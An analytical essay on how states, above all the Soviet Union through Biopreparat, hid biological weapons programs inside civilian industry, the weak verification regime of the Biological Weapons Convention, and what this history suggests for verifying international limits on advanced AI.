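# Covert Weapons Programs Hidden in Civilian Industry, and Their Lessons for Tool-Only AI Rules

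## What the weapons bans permit and why that gives cover

Several states have run secret weapons programs inside civilian science and industry, in vaccine institutes, drug factories and pesticide plants, for example. The treaties that ban these weapons mostly permit civilian uses of the same technology, which leaves in place the people, equipment and buildings that a violator needs. An outsider who visits such a site sees things the law allows and has to work out what they are for.

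States have taken this furthest in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, in force since March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) put its membership at 187 states. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran the largest known program in breach of the treaty through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The best-documented program is Iraq's, which UN inspectors pieced together after 1991. Technology is "dual-use" when it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. "Civilian cover" here means the lawful institution, product or purpose that hides weapons work, and a "cover story" is the innocent explanation that its owners give for a site, a purchase or an activity.

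### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring two things. The first is microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including disease prevention and protection. The second is weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, note that the article does not mention use in war because its drafters did not want to seem to replace the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which already banned such use. The article does not list forbidden organisms or machines. On its plain wording, "equipment" means a device for spreading an agent and does not cover the vessel used to grow it.

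Makers of drugs, enzymes and animal feed all own fermenters, which are closed tanks where microbes multiply under controlled conditions. The same tank, pumps and operators can grow a harmless production strain for commercial use or a pathogen for a bomb. Growing a pathogen for a bomb puts the owner's state in breach of Article I. But finding a pathogen in the tank doesn't prove a breach, since some vaccine makers have to grow dangerous microbes to make their product. An inspector would need to know which organism it was, how much the plant grew, where it all went, and whether the stated purpose could account for those answers.

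A vaccine laboratory is even harder to distinguish from a weapons program because both need the same kinds of rooms and specialists. The laboratory may lawfully keep live pathogens, maintain sealed rooms to protect its staff, infect animals to test vaccines, and employ people who have spent their careers on one disease. Defensive military research is closer still to weapons work because its staff study the threat itself, and the treaty permits this research as "protective".

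It made sense to define the ban by purpose, because a list of forbidden agents goes out of date, while a ban on purposes also covers agents that nobody has yet found or made. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 uses the same principle, which arms controllers call the general purpose criterion. The drawback is that compliance depends on intention, which leaves few physical traces.

This cover matters more because a military-scale program needs a large plant. Meselson and colleagues describe X-201, an American plant for bacterial weapons from before the United States gave up such arms in 1969. Together with the works that filled the munitions, it needed a 5-megawatt power supply and an initial staff of 858. They add that a state could make crude and unreliable weapons with much less. But a government that wants dependable ones has to explain a large plant, which is easiest in an industry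 where large plants are normal.

### What the treaty lacks

The BWC has no inspectorate. Article V requires members to consult one another when problems arise. Article VI allows a member to complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The drafters left everything else to each state's own intelligence services. According to Meselson and colleagues, the United States had already decided that renouncing the weapons alone served its interests and did not want the delay of negotiating inspections, while the Soviet Union at that time generally opposed international verification. Sweden and others asked for more verification but did not get it. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons send inspectors into plants under the nuclear and chemical treaties. The BWC's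 standing staff is a support unit, which Wasil and colleagues put at three full-time people in 2024.

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange declarations every year. Because this is a political undertaking outside the treaty text, a state that files nothing, or files something false, faces no set penalty, and nobody has the job of checking. At first the forms covered laboratories with the highest level of biological containment, laboratories one level down if they specialised in defence work, and unusual outbreaks of disease. By 1991 nearly 40 of the more than 100 members had filed, though the rules did not clearly require states with nothing to report to file.

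The criteria left odd gaps. Meselson and colleagues point out that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground, a site of obvious interest, apparently fell outside them. Members have since widened the forms to cover defence programs, publications and vaccine plants. The Soviet Union took part from early on, while Biopreparat was operating, and listed eight research centres or laboratories with maximum containment and four military ones at the next level down.

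### The protocol of 2001 and the talks of 2026

In September 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding instrument that would fix this. Dando and Whitby (2024) took part in the negotiations they describe in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, as members of a University of Bradford project that supplied the diplomats with papers and supported the outcome. The draft protocol would have made declarations compulsory, added visits to check them, allowed investigations of suspected violations, and created a small organisation to administer these measures. States would have had to declare sites including defence programs, high-containment laboratories doing certain kinds of work, vaccine producers, and other production plants above a set capacity.

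On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiation collapsed. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a determined state, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States had looked at the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. Mahley also warned, in a remark that Wasil and colleagues quote, that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

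The Bradford group responded within weeks with a paper that called the decision a huge mistake. It pointed out that Mahley himself had told the 1994 conference that the United States supported a binding regime with declarations and site visits, and that the United States had co-sponsored a paper along those lines in 1998. The group said that no inspection system for any weapon delivers complete information, and that the draft was meant to build confidence over time, which requires less than proof. It added that without declarations and visits, governments would go on relying on press reports and on intelligence estimates, which tend toward the worst case.

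The reply is strong on consistency and on the missing alternative, but weaker on undeclared facilities. The draft did allow investigations, but somebody has to suspect a particular place first, and a good cover story is meant to prevent that. Mahley also complicated the American case in 2010, when he wrote that the protocol had never been a priority for senior US officials, and that agencies had done the work needed to criticise other countries' proposals but not to offer better ones. The episode is therefore poor evidence that inspecting biology is impossible, because the US government studied the obstacles closely but never looked seriously for a way round them.

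Discussion of verification remained stalled until 2022, when the United States told a BWC review conference it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". The conference set up a working group with seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. By the end of August 2026, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

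The figure overstates the progress. The verification passages mostly set out what future talks might discuss, and if the report as a whole fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists controls on transfers of materials and technology among the points still in dispute. The group has five working days left, 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027, and even complete success there would not give the BWC an inspectorate.

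### When inspection is possible

Some dual-use technologies have working inspection systems, so dual use alone can't be the obstacle. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe proposed that two properties determine whether inspection works.

They call one property distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by physical appearance, by how far military and civilian development follow the same path, by whether the two look different once deployed, and by how fast someone could convert one into the other. The other property is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it is high for cheap technology with many uses.

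Low distinguishability makes violations hard to detect, so states need more intelligence or more intrusive inspection. High integration makes it riskier to let inspectors in, because they will see much besides what they came to check. An inspector who enters a shipyard to count battleships also learns about every other vessel there. Arms control therefore involves a trade-off between detection and disclosure, in which the parties must reveal enough to expose cheating without giving rivals their military or commercial secrets. Mahley raised both problems in the American objections of 2001, complaining that the protocol would detect too little cheating and reveal too much sensitive information.

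The two properties give four combinations.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | Disclosure is the problem, so states watch from outside or restrict visits. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Detection is the problem, but states can accept inspectors. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" in which both problems are severe. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

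Civilian and military versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried and failed to freeze their missile forces. Soviet space launchers and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides reached agreements. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. As civilian spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, each side feared that the other's could attack satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to settle the question could expose too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons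 ended without an agreement.

Nuclear technology is the encouraging case because states agreed to inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors on site can tell which it is doing. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspectors because a rival who sees inside a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security objection.

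The data set behind this covers 24 weapons technologies, counted as 29 episodes because several changed category over time. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. The lack of contrary evidence calls for some caution, because the ratings come from the researchers' own case studies of negotiations whose outcomes they knew.

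Biology, the episode the paper rates as moderate, matters most here. The paper puts it in the dead zone from 1953 on, as molecular biology spread through the economy. Yet biology after 1953 gets the same scores as chemistry, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, narrow military use and wide civilian use. Chemistry ended up with an intrusive inspection system and biology with none. The paper puts chemistry under the easier heading because chemical weapons have only a niche military role, but it describes biological weapons the same way. Something outside the two properties must explain the difference. The physical features of living agents may be part of it, since a microbe is tiny and a small stock can multiply. Politics is the other possible explanation, and Mahley's recollections suggest it.

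### Three ways to hide

A state that wants to use civilian industry as cover can do it in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

A state can hide forbidden work inside a declared site, meaning one it has reported to inspectors. The inspectors know the address and may have a right to enter, so the deception has to survive their visits. Inspectors faced this problem after the First World War, when the Allies sent them into German industry, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The online appendix by Vaynman and Volpe cites the historian Richard Shuster on how inspectors struggled to tell general machinery from war machinery, and on the firm Rhein-Metall, which made artillery under the guise of railway work.

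Meselson and colleagues suggested in 1991 that declared biological sites should do no secret work at all. Visitors could see any room and talk to any employee, and foreign scientists or safety officers could work there for long periods. Inspectors would only have to establish that a site was open, which is often easier than working out what a tank is for. Governments would have to give up secrecy in lawful defence research, and companies that guard trade secrets would presumably object as well.

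Alternatively, the state can use an undeclared site labelled as a civilian one, such as a vaccine works or a fertiliser company. The site may be undeclared because the state left it off its list or because the rules never required it to be there. Routine inspection of declared sites will not find it, however thorough. The usual remedy is a challenge inspection, which one state can demand at another's suspected site, but somebody must first know which site to inspect. Under the CWC, such an inspection can start within 12 hours of notice. The accused state has no right to refuse it, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop it.

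A state can also build standby capacity, meaning civilian plants designed for a quick switch to weapons production. Until the switch, there may be no agent or weapon for inspectors to find, even by sampling. It is hard to say whether such a plant breaches Article I, which bans agents without a peaceful justification and equipment for using them. A factory that is idle or making civilian products is neither. Inspectors have to argue from the plant's design and ask why it has capacity or safety features that its product does not need. The faster a plant can be converted, the more dangerous it is, because a slow switch gives outsiders time to notice. US officials saw the same problem in nuclear technology as early as 1968, when the State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programs would also be closest to a bomb.

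Real programs mix these methods, and a site can shift from one method to another, for example when a government reports a plant only after outsiders have asked about it.

### Tool-only rules for AI

A tool-only regime is a set of rules that would permit narrow or limited AI tools and ban systems that are more general, autonomous or superhuman. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys proposals for international limits, including Anthony Aguirre's view that developers should never build some levels of capability. Its working case is a compute threshold, a cap on the computing used to train a model. Permitted and banned systems could share chips, data centres and engineers, so a regulator might struggle to tell them apart, as the inspector did with the fermenter. People who favour limits study the weapons treaties to learn what a workable ban needs, and Wasil and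 colleagues conclude from the BWC's record that an AI agreement would need robust verification. Sceptics find grounds for doubt in the same history. Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian AI to look alike and to spread through both armed forces and economies, which would put it in the dead zone. They advise governments to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that this means acting after the damage. The chemical weapons treaty gives some reason to doubt so firm a verdict, because it has inspectors despite a very large civilian industry. It is an imperfect precedent, since armies have few uses for poison gas and may have many for AI.

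## How the Soviet Union built its civilian cover

The Soviet Union started a germ weapons program in 1928, and by the late 1960s it was going badly. Igor Domaradskij, who directed two plague institutes before he joined Biopreparat, recalled that the high command had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, suggests two reasons: generals with nuclear missiles saw little use for germs, and Soviet biology was weak. Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and until 1964 the state kept genetics out of teaching and research. When American laboratories learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists could not do the same.

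In 2012, Zilinskas, a microbiologist who had inspected Iraqi sites for the UN, and Milton Leitenberg of the University of Maryland published a 900-page history of the program, though the two do not always agree.

### Money for a backward science

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist in his thirties, wanted to close the gap with the West. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, and soon afterwards was one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which oversaw Soviet weapons development. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Ovchinnikov judged that Soviet leaders would fund a weapon more readily than a science, so he argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new pathogens.

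Ovchinnikov put the case to the party's Central Committee in a memorandum of 1970 or early 1971. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989. He never read the memorandum and relied on what friends in the Academy had told him. In 2013 slides hosted by CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg attributes the memorandum to four scientists, including Ovchinnikov, and calls their motive parochial because they were competing for research money. Ovchinnikov is said to have remarked that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal. A version about vaccines and viruses had reached the *Wall Street Journal* by 1984, while the program was still secret.

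Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed credit Ovchinnikov with winning over the leadership, and several said that weapons did not interest him personally. This helps explain why the cover was so good, since a program whose chief promoter wanted modern biology was bound to fund a good deal of it. In June 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, truthfully but incompletely, that he had Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology for medicine and agriculture.

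Ovchinnikov still needed the military. According to a senior General Staff officer, Brezhnev disliked military questions and left force planning to the defence ministry. Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff made the real decision and that the main advocate was Yefim Smirnov, a physician and general who had run its biological directorate since the 1950s. He infers this from how the Soviet Union chose its other weapons, because the records of the biological decision remain closed. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC. He names a slightly wider group behind the program, made up of senior academicians, Smirnov's officers and the VPK.

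It is unclear how keen the military was on the new weapons. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff probably did not resist once it had the prospect of a new weapon. Leitenberg's CISSM slides describe the ministry as "not enthused" and still partly attached to its older methods. The stockpile fits Leitenberg's account better, because in 1990 it still contained only genetically unmodified strains.

### Distrust of the American renunciation

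President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and reporters watched the destruction of the stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Smirnov probably told his colleagues that the United States had simply moved the work into companies and universities, an arrangement that Soviet officials were about to build themselves. The claim had some basis, because the US Army later told Congress that its old program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms.

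American deception may have encouraged the Soviet program. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret American program continued. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history suggests that such stories may have helped drive the Soviet effort. The summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says only that the campaign may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

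By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception made no difference to the decision. His reasons were that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, and that nothing he heard in interviews suggested it had mattered. The papers are weak evidence, since they begin fifteen years after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, but the informants he lists are Politburo staff, diplomats and program scientists. He lists no General Staff officers, who made the decision according to Zilinskas.

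It is unclear whether the leaders believed their own accusation. Zilinskas assumes that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence knew the Americans had stopped but did not necessarily pass this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program in the two decades that followed. In his slides, he also suggests that the leaders may have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to get ahead. The 2012 history does not settle on a motive.

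### Founding Biopreparat

Accounts date Biopreparat's founding to 1973 or 1974 because they refer to different acts. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a secret Brezhnev decree of 1973 and dates the founding to that year. The book is the memoir of Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief and defected in 1992. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021) gives 1974. In April of that year Glavmikrobioprom, the state agency for the microbiological industry, issued the order that created Biopreparat as an organisation, and in June Biopreparat took over its first factories. Zilinskas traces the political order further back, to a top-secret edict of 1971.

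In 2013 Vadim Ivanov, who then ran Ovchinnikov's old institute, told a Russian newspaper that joint party and government decrees issued in 1973, 1981 and 1985 had governed the work. The decrees assigned the work to five institutes of the Academy of Sciences and to bodies under Glavmikrobioprom and the health and agriculture ministries. Ivanov was praising his predecessor and called the subject "biosecurity", in keeping with the official Russian line that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. His account of the decrees is useful evidence because he was not trying to admit wrongdoing.

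A separate 1974 edict ordered the use of modern biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The Soviet Union was now building civilian and secret military biotechnology industries at the same time, with the same kinds of buildings and graduates. The civilian industry provided a plausible explanation for a new institute going up in a forest outside Moscow.

Biopreparat formally belonged to Glavmikrobioprom but took its orders from the defence ministry's 15th Directorate. That directorate had replaced Smirnov's old one, and Smirnov led it until 1985. Other civilian bodies did parts of the work.

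| Organisation | Civilian or lawful role | Part in the weapons program | Main sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry, 15th Directorate | Military medicine and defence | Direction of the program, research, production and field tests | Kirov, Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk, Vozrozhdeniye Island |
| Biopreparat | Drugs, vaccines and pesticides | Weapons against people (code name Ferment) and standby capacity | Obolensk, Koltsovo ("Vector"), Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk, Berdsk, Omutninsk |
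| Agriculture ministry | Animal and plant disease | Weapons against livestock and crops (code name Ekology) | Vladimir, Pokrov, Golitsino, Otar, Tashkent |
| Health ministry | Control of plague and other epidemics | Defensive research, with strains and data for the weapons laboratories | Saratov, Rostov, Volgograd |
| Academy of Sciences | Basic research | Molecular genetics | Four or five institutes, mostly near Moscow |

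The VPK supervised all this. According to Alibek and Handelman, a special department in the state planning committee, headed by a general, handled the money because the government thought the budget too secret for civilian officials. A council of 25 members from the country's main scientific organisations gave advice.

Counts of sites vary with what each writer includes. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities for the defence, agriculture and health ministries and Biopreparat together, plus the island test site. Alibek and Handelman give more than forty for the network around Biopreparat. *Biopreparat*, a short profile by the Federation of American Scientists, gives some forty for Biopreparat alone, including a dozen major complexes. Leitenberg's slides list five main Biopreparat institutes and 40 further facilities, which would account for nearly all of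 his own total. The writers are probably counting the same forty-odd places under different headings.

According to Alibek and Handelman, the whole program employed more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, including some 30,000 in Biopreparat. Rimmington also gives more than 30,000 for Biopreparat, and other estimates run to 40,000. These figures include everyone on the payroll, many of whom made ordinary products. According to Leitenberg's slides, civilian work made up 15 per cent of the institutes' work and was done for cover. In the Federation of American Scientists profile, staff are divided about evenly between weapons and "cures and antidotes". The gap may come from differing definitions, since research on cures can include defence against germ weapons. The mix of work also differs between an antibiotics factory and a virus institute.

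### Real products and working factories

Much of what outsiders could see was genuine. By the 1980s Biopreparat was responsible for most Soviet biotechnological production. At Omutninsk, near Kirov, a chemical plant had been making biological pesticides since the 1960s, and more than ten thousand people lived or worked in the compound around it. Alibek arrived there in 1975 as a newly commissioned officer. He remembers trucks coming and going, schoolchildren playing, and guards at the front gate who never wore uniform. His new commander told him off for arriving in uniform.

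The pesticide line was used for training as well as cover. Trainees practised large-scale production on a harmless bacterium, learning methods that also worked for dangerous ones. Alibek says the plant's own workers did not know the real purpose of the training. They took the trainees for pampered graduates and made them scrub floors.

Even a visitor inside a weapons building might have seen little sign of weapons work. Building 107, a pilot plant that opened at Omutninsk in about 1980, had three zones, one inside another. The outer zone held offices and laboratories for harmless microbes, with daylight, white coats and party banners. According to Alibek, someone could spend a whole day there without realising what went on further in. This layout was ordinary safety practice, but it also kept outsiders away from the evidence.

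Foreign trade attracted little suspicion because the program could use standard equipment. When Alibek fitted out a laboratory in Berdsk, Siberia, in 1976, he unpacked fermenters from the United States and Japan, reactors from Czechoslovakia and glassware from France. Biopreparat also dealt openly with Western companies, and Rimmington interviewed British bioscience firms that had done business with it.

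The program's staff had cover too. Alibek carried two versions of his internal passport, one identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat and the other showing his military rank. Institutes used post office box numbers instead of addresses. The headquarters sat behind a wall in a former vodka merchant's mansion in Moscow, and its bland title gave no hint of biology.

### A different story for each audience

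Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and Biopreparat used more than one layer of them. The open version, for townspeople and anyone else without clearance, was that an institute did civilian research. The closed version was that it did secret work on defence against germ weapons. Only people with F clearance officially knew that the purpose was attack. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 out of 4,200 people held that clearance, according to Leitenberg's CISSM slides.

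The cover relied mainly on the claim that the work was defensive, because this explained the armed guards and the silence about results, which drug research could not. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) gives the example of a regional official who became curious about a local institute. He would hear that its work was defensive and therefore secret, and would have nothing further to ask.

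A real defensive program, Problem 5, helped the Soviet Union build its civilian cover. It was named after the fifth in a series of health ministry commissions on plague, cholera and other diseases. The defence ministry sent its requests to the health ministry, which passed them to a commission at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow. The commission then divided them among civilian laboratories. Each task had a code name such as "Lamp", and each microbe had a number. Institute directors sometimes spent hours translating an order into plain language for their scientists, then more time turning the results back into code. Most of the scientists never knew they were working on defence against germ weapons.

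The defensive laboratories also supplied the offensive program. They had standing orders to report especially virulent strains found in the field, and from 1983 the anti-plague institute at Volgograd supplied organisms and methods to two Biopreparat institutes for a weapons project. In 1987 the Soviet Union named the Volgograd institute among ten health ministry sites in its declaration to other BWC members. An outsider reading the declaration would have learned that the institute did defensive work and where it was, but not that it also supplied a weapons project. Meselson and colleagues proposed fully open sites to prevent this mixing of defensive and offensive work.

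### Compartments and briefings

Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5, since it was their cover, but the defensive scientists did not know about the weapons, with the possible exception of a few directors. Managers on the weapons side also knew only part of the program. Alibek did not meet anyone from the General Staff unit that dealt with bombers and missiles until 1988, when he was about to become Biopreparat's second-in-command. In the slides, Leitenberg lists only four men who "know everything" in 1990, including Mikhail Gorbachev, though he presumes that people at the VPK did too. Even papers for the Politburo referred to the subject as "Special Problems".

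Accounts differ on how well this cover deceived ordinary staff. Zilinskas wrote in the 2006 article that most scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Domaradskij, who was there, said that only someone naive and inexperienced could have failed to understand it. Alibek's recruiter told him in 1975 that the job had "something to do with biological defense", and Alibek assumed at once that there was more to it. Perhaps many people suspected the purpose but had no proof. The effect on secrecy was similar to that of ignorance, because a technician who only suspected something had little to report and good reason to keep quiet.

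The KGB gave staff who knew about the weapons work a reason to continue. Its two departments in each institute controlled documents and communications, and it called staff to briefings on the American threat. All the former scientists interviewed for the 2012 history had attended such briefings, where officers told them that the United States was developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The officers showed no evidence, and some listeners found the appeal crude. In Alibek's five-minute briefing, an officer told him that both countries had signed a treaty banning such weapons and that the Americans were lying. Alibek believed him, and says no official ever raised the ethics of the work with him again.

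Alibek's account conflicts with those of other Biopreparat scientists, who told Leitenberg that nobody had informed them of the treaty. They may be right about their own institutes. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the provisions that set out what it banned. Still, people who worked on illegal weapons have a reason to claim ignorance, and Alibek gains nothing by admitting that he knew.

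### Plants that could switch to weapons

Besides its stockpiles, the Soviet Union kept plants on standby. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. The practice was older than Biopreparat, as Khrushchev's government began building the Berdsk plant in 1957 and ordered the one at Omutninsk in 1958. Both made civilian microbiological products, while a defence ministry bureau kept their military sections ready. Biopreparat inherited both plants in 1974, along with most of the bureau's key staff.

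Berdsk shows why a plant held in reserve for wartime weapons production may start weapons research before any war begins. It was mainly meant for assembling small bombs and filling them with agent from elsewhere, but it could not guarantee that the bombs wouldn't leak on Soviet soldiers. According to Alibek, tests with harmless substitutes were not good enough, and the plant had no laboratory for working with the real agent. Headquarters ordered one, and Alibek and a colleague had it running within about four months. In January 1977 the commander came back from Moscow with two small ampoules of a live pathogen.

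The same pressure probably applies to any standby plant that has to work at short notice, because its crews need practice and its equipment needs testing. Alibek also mentions refrigerated stores of starter cultures at Penza, Kurgan and Stepnogorsk, without which production could not have begun. An inspector who can get in can therefore look for practice runs, equipment tests and stored cultures as well as empty tanks.

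Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, was the largest case. It took over production from the military plant at Sverdlovsk after the anthrax accident there in 1979. Its fermenters held 20,000 litres each, and by one estimate it could produce around 300 tonnes of agent in a ten-month cycle. Its official name was the Progress Scientific and Production Base, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk had names of the same kind. The agriculture ministry also kept reserve plants at Pokrov and Vladimir. Pokrov had rows of fermenters and egg incubators, which are also ordinary equipment for making animal vaccines.

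In his slides, Leitenberg also concludes from these plants that the Soviet Union presumably meant to use the thousands of tons it was preparing to make. After 1971 it could hardly have called this retaliation, because the United States had destroyed its own weapons. The inference is fair as far as capacity goes, but it doesn't establish whom the General Staff meant to attack. Leitenberg notes that the known delivery systems could have reached no part of the continental United States except Alaska, and he considers Europe and China the likelier targets.

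### Witnesses from one side only

Most of this evidence comes from people who worked on the civilian side. Russia keeps the military archives closed and has made it a crime to disclose details of the program. According to Zilinskas, none of the officers who ran the program has ever spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. He and Leitenberg interviewed about a dozen former program scientists and dozens of other people over roughly a decade. The scientists lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions. They had learned what they knew of military plans mostly from army colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. In 2006 Zilinskas described the military part of the program as larger and more important than the civilian part, so Biopreparat may be prominent in the histories partly because its former staff were willing to talk about it.

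Interviews with senior Soviet planners suggest how tight the secrecy was. American researchers questioned them about strategy between 1990 and 1993, and the results filled two volumes. Zilinskas found neither "biology" nor "biological" anywhere in them. The planners may not have known about the biological weapons program, or they may have kept quiet about it.

Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 show that the Politburo discussed the program from November 1986. The papers may be misleading, because Soviet officials deceived one another as well as foreigners. Leitenberg thinks a summary that Gorbachev received in May 1990 contained some disinformation. Rimmington has also drawn on official Biopreparat records in Russian state archives. The evidence for the program's existence and structure is therefore much firmer than the evidence for its purpose, about which even the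 best witnesses were guessing.

Alibek is the only source for several of the most striking claims, including the total of 60,000 staff, the spending of close to a billion dollars in 1990, the hundreds of tons of stored anthrax, and most of the detail about daily life at Omutninsk and Berdsk. He was well placed to know Biopreparat's payroll and budget, but less so the army's. He can also be wrong about history. For example, he says the 15th Directorate took charge under Khrushchev, but Zilinskas dates its creation to 1973.

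Alibek opens *Biohazard* with his most famous claim, that officers asked him at a 1988 meeting to help arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with germs. Leitenberg rejects this claim in the CISSM slides. Alibek did not mention such a weapon when American officials debriefed him, and US intelligence does not believe that it existed. Leitenberg accepts, however, that work on an SS-18 version began in the 1970s and then stalled, so the meeting may have taken place even if there was no working weapon.

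## How the Soviet program came to light

Western governments suspected a Soviet germ weapons program long before they could describe it. In a secret 1963 estimate, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was doing active research, but they had found no plant for mass production. They added that existing vaccine plants could supply agents "in quantity" (quoted in Leitenberg, 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*). For the next quarter of a century, analysts could find places that were able to make weapons but could not show that any of them did.

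### Suspect sites in the 1970s

Starting in the late 1970s, American intelligence agencies leaked the names of suspect Soviet sites to the press. By Leitenberg's count, six of these sites later turned out to belong to the civilian network. The agencies had therefore found part of the network a decade before they knew how its sites were connected.

Satellite pictures could not show the connection, because from above a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine institute or a lawful defence laboratory. The press stories added little because they came from the same agencies.

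Arkady Shevchenko, an adviser to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko who defected to the United States, provided evidence of intent. In his 1985 memoir, he recalled that the Soviet military had opposed any agreement on chemical or biological weapons. When the politicians wanted to sign the biological treaty for propaganda purposes, the generals refused to give up their stocks but told them to go ahead, since without international controls nobody would know. Shevchenko was well placed to hear this, but he named no site and was repeating what officials had told him. His account was still compatible with the army having kept just an old stockpile and a few laboratories of its own.

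### Rumours from Sverdlovsk

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, close to the Soviet émigré community, ran a brief item about a germ accident somewhere in Russia. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American papers on what followed. On 15 October the CIA reported an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths that May at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. CIA analysts knew of a suspect installation there and thought anthrax possible, but they would have been surprised if the Soviets were handling an agent without an effective vaccine or antidote.

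Early in 1980 the Frankfurt paper gave more detail, reporting an explosion in April 1979 at a secret military installation, a cloud of anthrax spores and about a thousand dead. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. This pointed to a serious emergency near the base but did not rule out a natural epidemic, because a government might also respond to one by closing roads and sending disinfectant.

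The CIA soon called its evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling". Some of its reasoning was wrong. Its analysts gave weight to reports that the army had handled the outbreak almost alone, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later reported that civilian commissions and city hospitals ran the response and that soldiers took little or no part. The analysts also thought that inhaled anthrax kills soon after exposure, so when the deaths went on for nearly two months, they assumed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later ones had eaten infected beef. In fact, a single release could account for all the deaths, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness.

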